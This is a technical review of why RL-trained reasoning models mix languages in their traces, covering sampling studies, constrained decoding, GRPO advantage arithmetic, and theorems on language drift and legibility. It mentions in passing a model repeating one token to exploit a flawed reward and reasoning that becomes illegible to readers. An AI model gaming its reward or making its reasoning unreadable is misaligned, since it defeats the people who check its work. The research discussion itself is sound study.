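| Training | Wang and colleagues | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero RL | none | none |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi k1.5, Magistral Small, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Gemma-3-4B |
| Mainly imitation | six distilled R1 models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | six distilled R1 models |
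| Undisclosed | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

CORE is useful for studying how models mix languages, but it can't show how often they do so in general. Lin and Jurgens took about 50 traces for each combination of model, language and dataset they included, so the 7,000 traces cover about 140 of 1,890 possible combinations. An overall percentage would depend heavily on which combinations they chose. The sampling settings also varied.

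For prompts in most languages, the mixed traces were mainly in English, but for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts they were often mainly in Chinese. The choice of models may have contributed to this, since Chinese companies developed or trained most of the models in the corpus.

### Testing in English and asking in Chinese

Lin and Jurgens left English prompts out of their measurements because these don't usually lead to mixing. Li and colleagues' results support that decision, and their examples suggest why. QwQ-32B-Preview habitually uses English names for methods, English phrases to express doubt about a step and an English heading for its answer. These are language switches after a Chinese prompt but not after an English one.

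A developer who tests only in English could easily miss the problem. QwQ-32B-Preview mixes languages in 0.6% of English traces, so someone who reads 50 of them has about a 74% chance of seeing no mixing. It mixes languages in 77.4% of Chinese traces, so someone who asks three questions in Chinese has about a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. With R1-Zero, a user would need to ask about ten questions in Chinese to have a two-in-three chance of seeing it.

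Adding a few Chinese questions to an English test doesn't help much if the developer reports only the overall rate of language mixing. On a test that was 90% English, QwQ-32B-Preview's overall rate would be about 8%, far above its rate on English questions and far below its rate on Chinese ones.

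## Whether language mixing helps or harms the answers

Researchers disagree about whether keeping a model's reasoning in one language, which makes it easier to read, lowers its accuracy. Li and colleagues think that a bilingual model switches to whichever language expresses an idea more exactly or in fewer tokens, so preventing the switch produces more wrong answers. The opposing view is that mixing is a by-product of training that contributes nothing to the reasoning and may disrupt it. Xie and colleagues concluded from their training run on puzzles that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability", and therefore recommended penalizing it.

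Li and colleagues illustrate their view with the English word "undefined", which QwQ-32B-Preview used in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless", and another can suggest that something has yet to be defined. Each takes two tokens, while the English word takes one. Xie and colleagues are less certain than their conclusion sounds, since they later speculate in the same paper that some Chinese tokens might produce internal states that help the model earn rewards.

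### Foreign words and lower rewards

Xie and colleagues compared the average reward of responses that contained a particular word with that of responses that didn't. Responses with certain foreign words generally had lower average rewards.

In the same comparison, however, responses with "re-evaluate" earned much higher rewards and those with "reevaluate" earned lower ones, though the hyphen can't have improved the logic. "Recheck" also went with lower rewards, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the model tended to write it when its answer was uncertain. A Chinese word could likewise be a sign that a solution was already going wrong.

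The main problem with any such comparison is that hard questions lead to longer traces, more mixing and more errors, so mixed traces can look worse even if mixing does no harm. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and mixes languages in 10% of its traces, then answers 100 hard ones with 40% accuracy and mixes languages in 50%. Even if mixing has no effect on accuracy, only 48% of the mixed traces will end in a correct answer, compared with 72% of the others.

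The bias can also make mixing look useful in comparisons across models or stages of training, because reinforcement learning can increase both accuracy and mixing.

Li and colleagues found that mixed responses at first scored higher than unmixed ones in Tina-Open-RS1, the small model that eventually mixed languages in every response. Before this training, mixed responses averaged 0.44 and unmixed ones 0.28. At step 800, the averages were 0.68 and 0.44, but by step 1,200 the unmixed responses were slightly ahead, at 0.61 to 0.56.

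Li and colleagues describe this as a comparison within groups of responses, which would control for question difficulty if all the responses in a group answered the same question. But the group average calculated from their figures is exactly the same for mixed and unmixed responses at every step, which suggests a single average over all the questions. The samples also seem small, with about 16 mixed responses at the start and nine unmixed ones at step 1,200.

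### Larger comparisons

Lin and Jurgens analyzed 80,532 test responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, to questions in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Their statistical model accounted for differences between questions, languages and reasoning models. The table shows how features of a response were related to the log-odds of a correct answer. Positive numbers mark features associated with correct answers.

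| Feature of the response | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Mainly English reasoning, compared with the prompt's language | +0.43 |
| More accurate choice of terms when switching | +0.18 |
| More even mix of languages | +0.18 |
| Change of language between reasoning and answer | +0.15 |
| More frequent switching | −0.10 |
| More fluent switching | −0.07 |

An increase of 0.43 raises a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to about 61%. The 0.43 is the largest figure in the table, but it concerns the main language of the trace more than the mixing. The result for an even mix may partly reflect the same advantage, since a more even mix can mean more English in a Hindi trace.

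The other results give some support to both views. Accurate switching was associated with correct answers and frequent switching with wrong ones, although frequency had no significant effect in the earlier analysis of the CORE corpus. The language model that rated accuracy may have given terms lower scores because the reasoning around them was wrong, in which case the rating partly measures the quality of the reasoning.

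Lin and Jurgens also changed how models switched. Fine-tuning on ordinary translation into English, with no examples of reasoning, made switches more accurate and less frequent, and raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points in four languages with little training text. They attribute part of the gain to the change in switching, but practicing translation could also have helped the models understand the questions.

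*x1* describes models trained to choose a reasoning language for each question. To study mixing separately, the researchers excluded questions on which a model deliberately changed its reasoning language. They compared the remaining responses with the original model's and calculated the net gain, which is the share of answers that became right minus the share that became wrong. On grade-school problems, the net gain was 0.26% where mixing increased and 0.21% where it decreased. On competition problems, the gains were 0.85% and 0.11%.

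The difference on grade-school problems is one response in 2,000. The difference on competition problems is larger and more interesting, but it is still a correlation. Answers also improved on balance where mixing had decreased, so more mixing can't explain all of the improvement.

### Holding a model to one language

Li and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by giving QwQ-32B-Preview the same questions with and without language mixing. To prevent mixing, they blocked all tokens from the unwanted language each time the model chose its next token.

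Restricting the model to Chinese on the Chinese version of MATH-500 lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, from 90.6% to about 85%, a net loss of 28 correct answers out of 500. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the restriction had no effect (p = 0.0017). Without the restriction, about 387 responses mixed languages, so the net loss was roughly one correct answer for every 14 mixed responses.

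The same constraint improved accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems from China's college entrance examination. The unconstrained model did better there with Chinese prompts (87.7%) than with English ones (84.3%). On MATH-500, it did slightly better with English prompts (92.6%). Li and colleagues conclude that switching to English is usually a good strategy for this model, but that the model also switches when Chinese would work better.

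Blocking tokens can also lower accuracy by itself, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If the model is about to write "polynomial" in the middle of a Chinese sentence, the constraint forces it to write the most probable Chinese token instead, even one it would rarely have put there. It then has to continue from an awkward beginning. A useful control would be to block equally probable Chinese tokens at similar points and see whether accuracy fell as much, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

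They also tested individual switches by preventing a natural switch or forcing an artificial one at a single point in a trace, then comparing the final answers with and without the switch. In the test portion of their MATH-500 data, 11% of 2,144 switches led to a correct answer that the model otherwise missed, 10% spoiled a correct answer, and 79% made no difference. Because the data included artificial switches, these figures don't describe the model's natural habits. But they suggest that most switches don't matter much, and that those that do are about as likely to hurt as to help.

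Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the model's internal activity which switches would help. They used it to block switches that looked harmful and force ones that looked helpful. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random splits of the data. But each test set had only about 100 MATH-500 problems or 24 Gaokao problems, so the average gain was less than two problems on MATH-500 and less than one on Gaokao Cloze.

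A probe trained on Gaokao problems gained 3.33 points on the 2024 AIME, which is one problem out of 30, while a probe trained on MATH-500 gained nothing.

In one example, the probe replaced the Chinese word for "elegant" with the English one in a trigonometry solution. Li and colleagues suggest that calling one's own solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese, but it's hard to see why that would affect the mathematics. A simpler explanation is that changing any word can change everything the model writes after it.

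### Holding a model to one script

Wang and colleagues blocked whole scripts instead of languages, because tokens from different scripts don't overlap. They did this only during the reasoning and let the model write its final answer freely. The table shows average accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles for three distilled R1 models.

| Prompt language | No constraint | Prompt's own script | Latin script | Chinese characters |
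|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

Restricting the reasoning to Latin script for English prompts, or to Chinese characters for Chinese prompts, lowered accuracy by only about one point. These constraints prevent mixing between English and Chinese, so mixing seems to have made little difference on these puzzles. Forcing the models to use the other of these two scripts lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points. The largest drop was for Hindi, where accuracy fell to 5% when the models had to reason in Hindi's own script.

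If mixing itself helped, models should do better with two scripts than with one. Average scores were never more than a point higher with both Latin script and Chinese characters allowed than with only the better of the two. However, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 81% of the Arabic puzzles when it could use both Arabic script and Chinese characters, compared with 37% for Arabic script alone and 45% for Chinese characters alone. The other two models showed no similar gain.

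Controlling the script is also an imprecise way to test the effect of language. A model can still switch freely between French and English because they share a script, and the Hindi result doesn't separate the effect of English from that of Latin letters.

### Prompting and rewarding for one language

Huang and colleagues measured how much accuracy their models lost when made to keep to one language. They had trained the models on Chinese and German problems, and the models had switched away from those languages. On MMath500, a version of MATH-500 in six languages, a prompt to keep to one language lowered the Chinese-trained model's average accuracy from 61.3% to 53.7%. The German-trained model's accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 60.5% with the prompt, but fell to 52.0% when they also rewarded language consistency.

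Accuracy for German fell only slightly with the prompt because the prompt hadn't made the model reason in German. It fell sharply only once the reward had made the model do so.

The way the reward was designed may have added to the loss in accuracy. Consistency and accuracy each counted for half, so a wrong answer with reasoning in German got the same reward as a correct answer with reasoning in English. In a published example, the model trained for consistency adds up the sales from a cake sale as $91 instead of $93 and gets the profit wrong. One example isn't enough to tell whether reasoning in German caused the mistake.

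A much larger study found a smaller loss of accuracy. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models in 11 languages, with a bonus for reasoning either in English or in the prompt's language. Only responses with correct answers could earn the bonus. For languages used in training, accuracy averaged 1.3 to 4.1 points higher with the English bonus than with the prompt-language bonus, depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

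In a few of these runs, the English bonus didn't change the language of the traces, and accuracy stayed close to that of the models rewarded for using the prompt's language. As in the German experiment, accuracy changed only when the language did. But both bonuses favoured a single language, so the comparison doesn't show whether mixing languages would have worked better than using either one alone.

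Using several languages during training may also improve answers. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each training question five times, once in any language and four times in languages chosen at random. The trained model averaged 56.6% across four multilingual benchmarks, compared with 54.2% for one trained only on English responses. The languages varied between attempts, so the gain isn't evidence that switching languages within a trace helps.

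### The direction of the constraint

Most of these results can be explained by whether a constraint moves a model away from its stronger language. Accuracy fell when models had to reason in Hindi script, when Chinese-trained models could no longer use English, and when models had to use Chinese characters on English puzzles. It rose when models were limited to Latin script on Hindi puzzles and to Chinese on Gaokao problems. It barely changed when models stayed in a script they already handled well.

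*x1* provides further support. As Qwen3 models grew from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, their accuracy on grade-school problems became more even across languages, so they gained less from choosing a different reasoning language.

This explanation concerns the choice of a main language and fits the MATH-500 experiment less well. Only 4.28% of QwQ-32B-Preview's tokens were in English, yet blocking them lowered the model's score by 5.6 points. Either a few English words mattered a great deal where they occurred, or blocking them disrupted the traces. Blocking improved results on Gaokao problems, so it isn't always harmful, but that test was small. The best evidence that mixing within a trace helps comes from one model on one benchmark, and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

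DeepSeek found in its own experiment that a language reward slightly lowered coding performance. That result doesn't establish whether language mixing helps or harms the answers, because the experiment used a fine-tuned model and changed the training objective.

None of these tests shows whether R1-Zero's own mixing improved its answers. Li and colleagues ran their constraint only on QwQ-32B-Preview, and Wang and colleagues only on distilled models. Anyone could repeat the experiment on R1-Zero's public weights, but MATH-500 would probably be too small to detect an effect. R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of its responses to the Chinese problems. If blocking the mixing led to one fewer correct answer for every 14 mixed responses, as it did for QwQ-32B-Preview, R1-Zero would lose about four answers out of 500. A convincing test would need many more questions, or harder ones on which the model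 mixed languages more often.

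## Why training on final answers lets the language change

R1-Zero's reward had no term for language, so training could affect the model's language only indirectly. GRPO alone could have this effect because it reinforces everything in a correct response. If responses that mix languages are correct more often than other responses to the same question, training makes mixing more common.

### Mixed and unmixed responses in one group

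In a group of 16 responses with 4 correct, each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Suppose that 3 of the 4 correct responses and 6 of the 12 wrong ones mix languages. The advantages of the mixed responses add up to

$$3 \times 1.732 - 6 \times 0.577 \approx +1.73$$

and those of the unmixed responses to

$$1 \times 1.732 - 6 \times 0.577 \approx -1.73$$

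On balance, training makes the mixed responses more likely and the others less likely. One-third of the mixed responses are correct, compared with one in seven of the unmixed ones. If only 1 of the 4 correct responses were mixed, training would discourage mixing. If 2 were mixed, both totals would be zero.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of the $G$ responses that are mixed, and let $a_{\text{mixed}}$ and $a_{\text{unmixed}}$ be the accuracy of each kind. Then

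$$\text{total advantage of mixed responses} = \frac{G\,p\,(1-p)\,(a_{\text{mixed}} - a_{\text{unmixed}})}{\text{std}}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. For a given gap in accuracy, $p(1-p)$ makes the push about 25 times stronger when half the responses are mixed than when 1% are. A change of language should therefore start slowly and then speed up. Llama-3.2-3B's move from Ukrainian to English, most of which took place between steps 100 and 250, fits this pattern.

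The same arithmetic applies to any feature that some responses have and others lack. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It mainly concerns misaligned behaviour, but language switching is also a trait.

Mixed responses can also do better than the others by luck. If exactly half of the 16 responses are mixed and mixing has nothing to do with correctness, their total is positive in about 28% of groups, negative in another 28% and zero in the rest. These chance gains and losses largely cancel out over a long run, and R1-Zero's run had about 333,000 groups. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek experiment, training on random rewards left the language of the traces almost unchanged. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to cause a large change, though the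 reward does nothing to reverse a small one.

### The puzzle of Chinese words in Logic-RL

Xie and colleagues' training run on knights-and-knaves puzzles seems to contradict this arithmetic. Chinese words became more common in the model's English responses, even though responses containing certain foreign words earned lower rewards on average. If mixed responses did worse, training should have made them rarer.

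In one published trace, the model switches to Chinese and then reaches a wrong answer. It goes through the statements of a puzzle's six characters in English, then changes to Chinese to test whether Jacob is a knight. It concludes that Sophia, Evelyn and Jacob are knights and that Benjamin, Michael and James are knaves. But Benjamin said that if Sophia is a knight, so is Evelyn. Under the model's answer, that statement is true, which is impossible because knaves always lie. The only consistent solution is that Jacob is a knave and everyone else is a knight. This is a logical mistake that the model could also have made in English.

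Differences between puzzles could explain the contradiction. Before training, the model solved 40% of three-character puzzles but only 2% of seven-character ones, and Xie and colleagues trained it on all sizes together. Suppose that it mixes languages more often on hard puzzles, and that mixing goes with better answers at each level of difficulty:

| Puzzle | Mixed responses correct | Unmixed responses correct | Total advantage of mixed responses in GRPO |
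|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 2 of 2 | 10 of 14 | +1.15 |
| Harder | 3 of 9 | 1 of 7 | +1.73 |
| Both together | 5 of 11 (45%) | 11 of 21 (52%) | |

Mixed responses look worse in the combined figures, yet training would reinforce them on both puzzles.

Averages can mislead even when all the responses are to the same puzzle. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model may use mixing as a "hidden fallback", which would mean it tends to switch when a solution is already going badly. Suppose 25% of all responses to a puzzle are correct, but once the model is stuck, it succeeds 5% of the time if it continues in English and 15% if it changes to Chinese. Responses with Chinese then score below average. Once the model is stuck, however, the average advantage is about −0.23 for changing to Chinese and −0.46 for staying in English. Training therefore discourages English more strongly, and because the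 two probabilities add up to one, Chinese becomes more likely. Adding up advantages over whole responses, as in the first example, is only a rough guide when the choice to switch depends on how the solution is going.

Xie and colleagues also trained without GRPO, using a modified version of REINFORCE++. In its usual form, REINFORCE++ compares each response with the whole batch instead of with other responses to the same question, so a correct response to an easy puzzle gets as much credit as a correct response to a hard one. This adds noise but doesn't by itself favour foreign words. Chance may have mattered more than in R1-Zero's run, since Xie and colleagues list a training batch size of only 8. But they describe the rise in Chinese words as steady, without sudden jumps, and chance wouldn't usually produce that pattern.

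Part of the rise may reflect longer responses, since average length grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens in the first 1,000 steps. If the researchers counted Chinese words per response, the count could have quadrupled with no change in the share of Chinese words. Their comparison of rewards also covered only the answer reward, which ranged from −2 to 2, and left out the format reward of 1 or −1.

Differences between the puzzles are probably the best explanation, because other studies found longer responses and more mixing on hard puzzles. Comparing mixed and unmixed responses to the same puzzle would test this, but Xie and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

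### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make a more general argument. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, and in their analysis a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. They define a model's language drift as its average distance from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

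Here $x$ is a question, $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ gives the probability that people would write each combination of reasoning and answer, and $\pi$ gives the probability that the model would write it. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model gives less probability to what people would write. Nobody can calculate $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as unknown but fixed.

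Sullivan and Koller prove that training on final answers sets no upper limit on drift (Theorem 1). They imagine a model that writes the least human-like trace possible and then gives the right answer, and they blend it with the starting model. As the imagined model's share of the blend increases, the drift grows without limit, but the expected reward never falls below its starting level.

According to Theorem 2, supervised fine-tuning limits how far a model can move from human language. Fine-tuning brings the model closer to a fixed set of examples, and those examples are a fixed distance from human language.

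By Theorem 3, whatever limit a developer sets on drift from human language, some higher limit makes a higher expected reward possible. This is because a perfect model would give zero probability to the wrong answers people sometimes write, which makes its drift infinite under this definition. Getting closer to perfect accuracy therefore eventually requires more drift.

### What the theorems leave open

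Sullivan and Koller distinguish permitting drift from causing it. They model a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and the proof of Theorem 1 goes directly from the starting model to the strange one. Real training moves in small steps and can reinforce only what the model writes. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which would make extreme drift unlikely even though the reward allows it.

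The limit in Theorem 2 may also be too high to matter. It depends on the largest ratio of the probability that people would write a text to the probability that it would appear among the examples. If each token of a 100-token passage were twice as likely in people's writing as in the examples, the ratio for that passage would be about $10^{30}$. The theorem would also hold for fine-tuning on garbled examples, which would teach the model to write garbled text.

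Theorem 3 doesn't require any change in the wording of the traces. Suppose people answer a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write first. A model writes exactly the same traces but gets 99.9% of the answers right. Its drift is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.999} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 0.37$$

and at 99.9999% accuracy it is about 1.06. The drift comes entirely from the answers.

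Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this possibility but argue that it still counts as language drift. They reason that if a model writes a typical human trace for a problem people usually get wrong, and then gives the right answer, the trace must mean something different from what it would mean if a person wrote it. This is reasonable for very hard problems but less convincing for ordinary ones, where a model could raise its accuracy without making its traces harder to read, just by making fewer slips or by writing good human solutions more often than people do.

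The definition also tracks readability poorly in other ways. A model that writes like a person 90% of the time and produces gibberish the other 10% has a drift of at most 0.11, since $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, while a model that gives the same flawless English solution every time it sees a given question has infinite drift.

Sullivan and Koller suggest that Theorem 3 may explain why DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered performance. But that reward is based on the share of words in one language, which is not a limit on drift as they define it. They have not tested the theorem with an experiment, though they say they plan to.

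### The missing KL term

The theorems also leave out the KL penalty. A strong penalty with a fixed reference model could limit changes of language, so a proof without one may not apply to every run.

Leaving out the KL penalty makes little difference in R1-Zero's case. Suppose the reference model wrote one trace in 1,000 in Chinese, and the model being trained came to write every trace in Chinese but otherwise behaved the same. The KL divergence between them would be $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001, so the penalty would be about 0.007, tiny compared with the advantages.

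The penalty also went back to zero whenever DeepSeek replaced the reference model, which it did every 400 steps, or about 25 times in the run. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

### Whether mixing counts as drift

It is doubtful that the theorems apply to language mixing. In a footnote, Sullivan and Koller say it is unclear to what extent mixing is genuine drift, because bilingual people also switch languages. The answer depends on whose language $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ describes. A bilingual engineer is quite likely to write a Chinese solution with English technical terms, while someone who speaks only Chinese is very unlikely to.

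Sullivan and Koller also exclude cases in which a model learns to repeat one token to exploit a flawed reward, because they are interested in new but internally coherent uses of language. The endless repetition that DeepSeek mentions on R1-Zero's model card, and gibberish like Mistral-7B's, may therefore fall outside their subject.

### An experiment with three small models

The theorems don't predict when drift will occur, so Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour on tasks the base model can't solve. If the base model already shows the necessary behaviour, training can just make it more frequent (behaviour sharpening), and the language should stay much the same.

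The experiment used three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the GSM8K problems. Each model was trained separately with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and with reinforcement learning using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each combination of model and method was run with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. They gave each partial trace, without the question, to three small instruction-tuned models and asked them to guess the final answer. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. A negative difference in the table means traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than traces from fine-tuning.

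| Base model | First answer correct before training | Last answer correct before training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Sullivan and Koller found similar differences when they compared checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy: −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen. These figures are areas under a curve across the ten cut-off points, not percentages. The scale of the paper's other results suggests that Llama's −0.24 corresponds to an average gap of only about three percentage points.

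The behaviour-sharpening explanation is based on the two columns for accuracy before training. After answering, every base model went on to invent and answer more questions until it reached the length limit, and the reward program checked only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was often right, so it could earn much more reward just by learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller estimate that this accounts for about two-thirds of its improvement. Llama and Gemma rarely gave a correct answer at any point, so they had to learn something new, and only their traces became harder to follow.

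### Limits of the behaviour-sharpening explanation

Of the three models, only Qwen showed behaviour sharpening, and it differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy. Alibaba trained it on different text, and it has about 50% more parameters. A better test would use one base model on both easy and hard problems. Sullivan and Koller say GSM8K was the only suitable dataset they found with worked solutions that all three models could learn from.

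The legibility score depends on how well small models guess an answer, not on how well a person can follow the reasoning. A trace that reaches its final calculation early makes the answer easier to guess than one that leaves it to the last line, even if both are equally clear. Fine-tuned models also imitate GSM8K's own solutions, which would give their traces an advantage if the instruction-tuned readers saw similar text in training, as they may have.

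The traces Sullivan and Koller print are odd but mostly readable, and all are in English. In a problem about a $100 dog-grooming bill with a 30% discount, the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning writes that "The total cost of the dog is $100", confusing the dog with the grooming, and then gets the right answer, $70. In another, it subtracts in the wrong order, writing $2 - 25 = 23$. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this drift is much milder than the illegible reasoning in some frontier models.

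Sullivan and Koller also tested how well models could follow traces from other runs that started from the same base model. Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning followed each other's traces less well than fine-tuned ones did (−0.17 and −0.09), while the Qwen models did better (0.56). They conclude that each run drifts in its own direction. Wholesale language switches don't fit that conclusion, since models trained on other languages have mostly reverted to English.

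Sharpening can also change a model's language. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on Chinese mathematics problems, and it stopped reasoning in Chinese altogether. The base model could already solve such problems in English, so training only had to make it do this more often. Readers would notice the switch immediately, but it requires no new behaviour. Either the hypothesis is wrong about such switches, or it doesn't apply to them because they aren't drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense.

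### Scripts inside the model

Models may also write in the language that dominates their internal processing. Wang and colleagues examined three distilled R1 models with the logit lens, which converts the activity in an intermediate layer into the token the model would write if it stopped at that layer. They recorded the script of the top token at each layer while the models worked on knights-and-knaves puzzles.

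With Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the layers of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Devanagari, the Hindi script, appeared only in the final ones. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose in both the layers and the written traces. Across difficulty levels, the correlation between these two shares was 0.88 to 0.94 for Hindi puzzles in all three models, and 0.72 to nearly 1 for Arabic ones.

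Each correlation is based on only seven levels of difficulty, so a value below about 0.75 could easily arise by chance. Both correlations for Arabic in the 70-billion-parameter model are below that. Difficulty may also affect the layers and the traces separately, which would make the two rise together without one causing the other. Causation could also run from the traces to the layers, because a model that is writing English will have English tokens in its later layers.

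Wang and colleagues didn't trace the internal preference to any stage of training. They studied models that had learned by imitation and had no measurements from before and after reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether that training created the preference or only exposed it. A preference for Latin script also can't explain why Chinese words appeared in Xie and colleagues' English traces. The preference fits R1-Zero better, because Li and colleagues found that the model mixed languages after Chinese prompts but not English ones.

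### Training on problems that are too hard

GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare successes, so a model that almost never succeeds can learn from lucky guesses. If one garbled response in a group of 16 contains the right number by chance and the other 15 fail, training strongly reinforces the garbled text. A few such lucky guesses could damage a weak model's language, and this may have contributed to Mistral-7B's gibberish.

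Sullivan and Koller expect hard problems to have the opposite effect in some cases, because a model that fails on nearly every group stays close to where it started. They use this to explain why Gemma, the least accurate of their models, drifted less than Llama. The two accounts are compatible if the most damaging problems are those a model occasionally solves by luck, rather than those it never solves.

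### What each explanation predicts

These explanations don't exclude one another, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction | Supporting evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model learned several languages | A model switches only into languages it already knows | Models used Chinese and Japanese that their later training problems did not contain | Doesn't predict when a model will switch |
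| Mixed responses are correct more often | The language moves towards the one in which the model is more accurate, slowly at first and then faster | Llama's accuracy rose as it changed from Ukrainian to English | No same-question comparison during R1-Zero's training |
| The model has an internal preference | The scripts in its layers show which way it will switch, and harder questions strengthen the effect | Hindi and Arabic puzzles in distilled models | Chinese words in English solutions |
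| The task requires new behaviour | Drift is greatest on tasks the base model can't solve, and differs between runs | Llama and Gemma on GSM8K | Qwen switched to English on problems it could already solve |
| Training is unstable | Garbled text appears along with cut-off responses and little progress | Mistral-7B | Capable models mix languages coherently |

Together, the first two explanations explain complete switches from one language to another well. The model learns a second language in pretraining, and later training reinforces that language if reasoning in it produces more correct answers, so the model doesn't need to invent anything.

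R1-Zero's own mixing is harder to explain. In Li and colleagues' counts, it mixed languages less often than its rambling base model, so training may have reduced mixing. GRPO could have this effect if the base model's mixed responses were wrong more often than the others, because rewarding correct answers would then make mixed responses rarer. To test this, researchers could sample many responses from the public base model to each of a set of Chinese questions and check whether the mixed ones were less likely to be correct.
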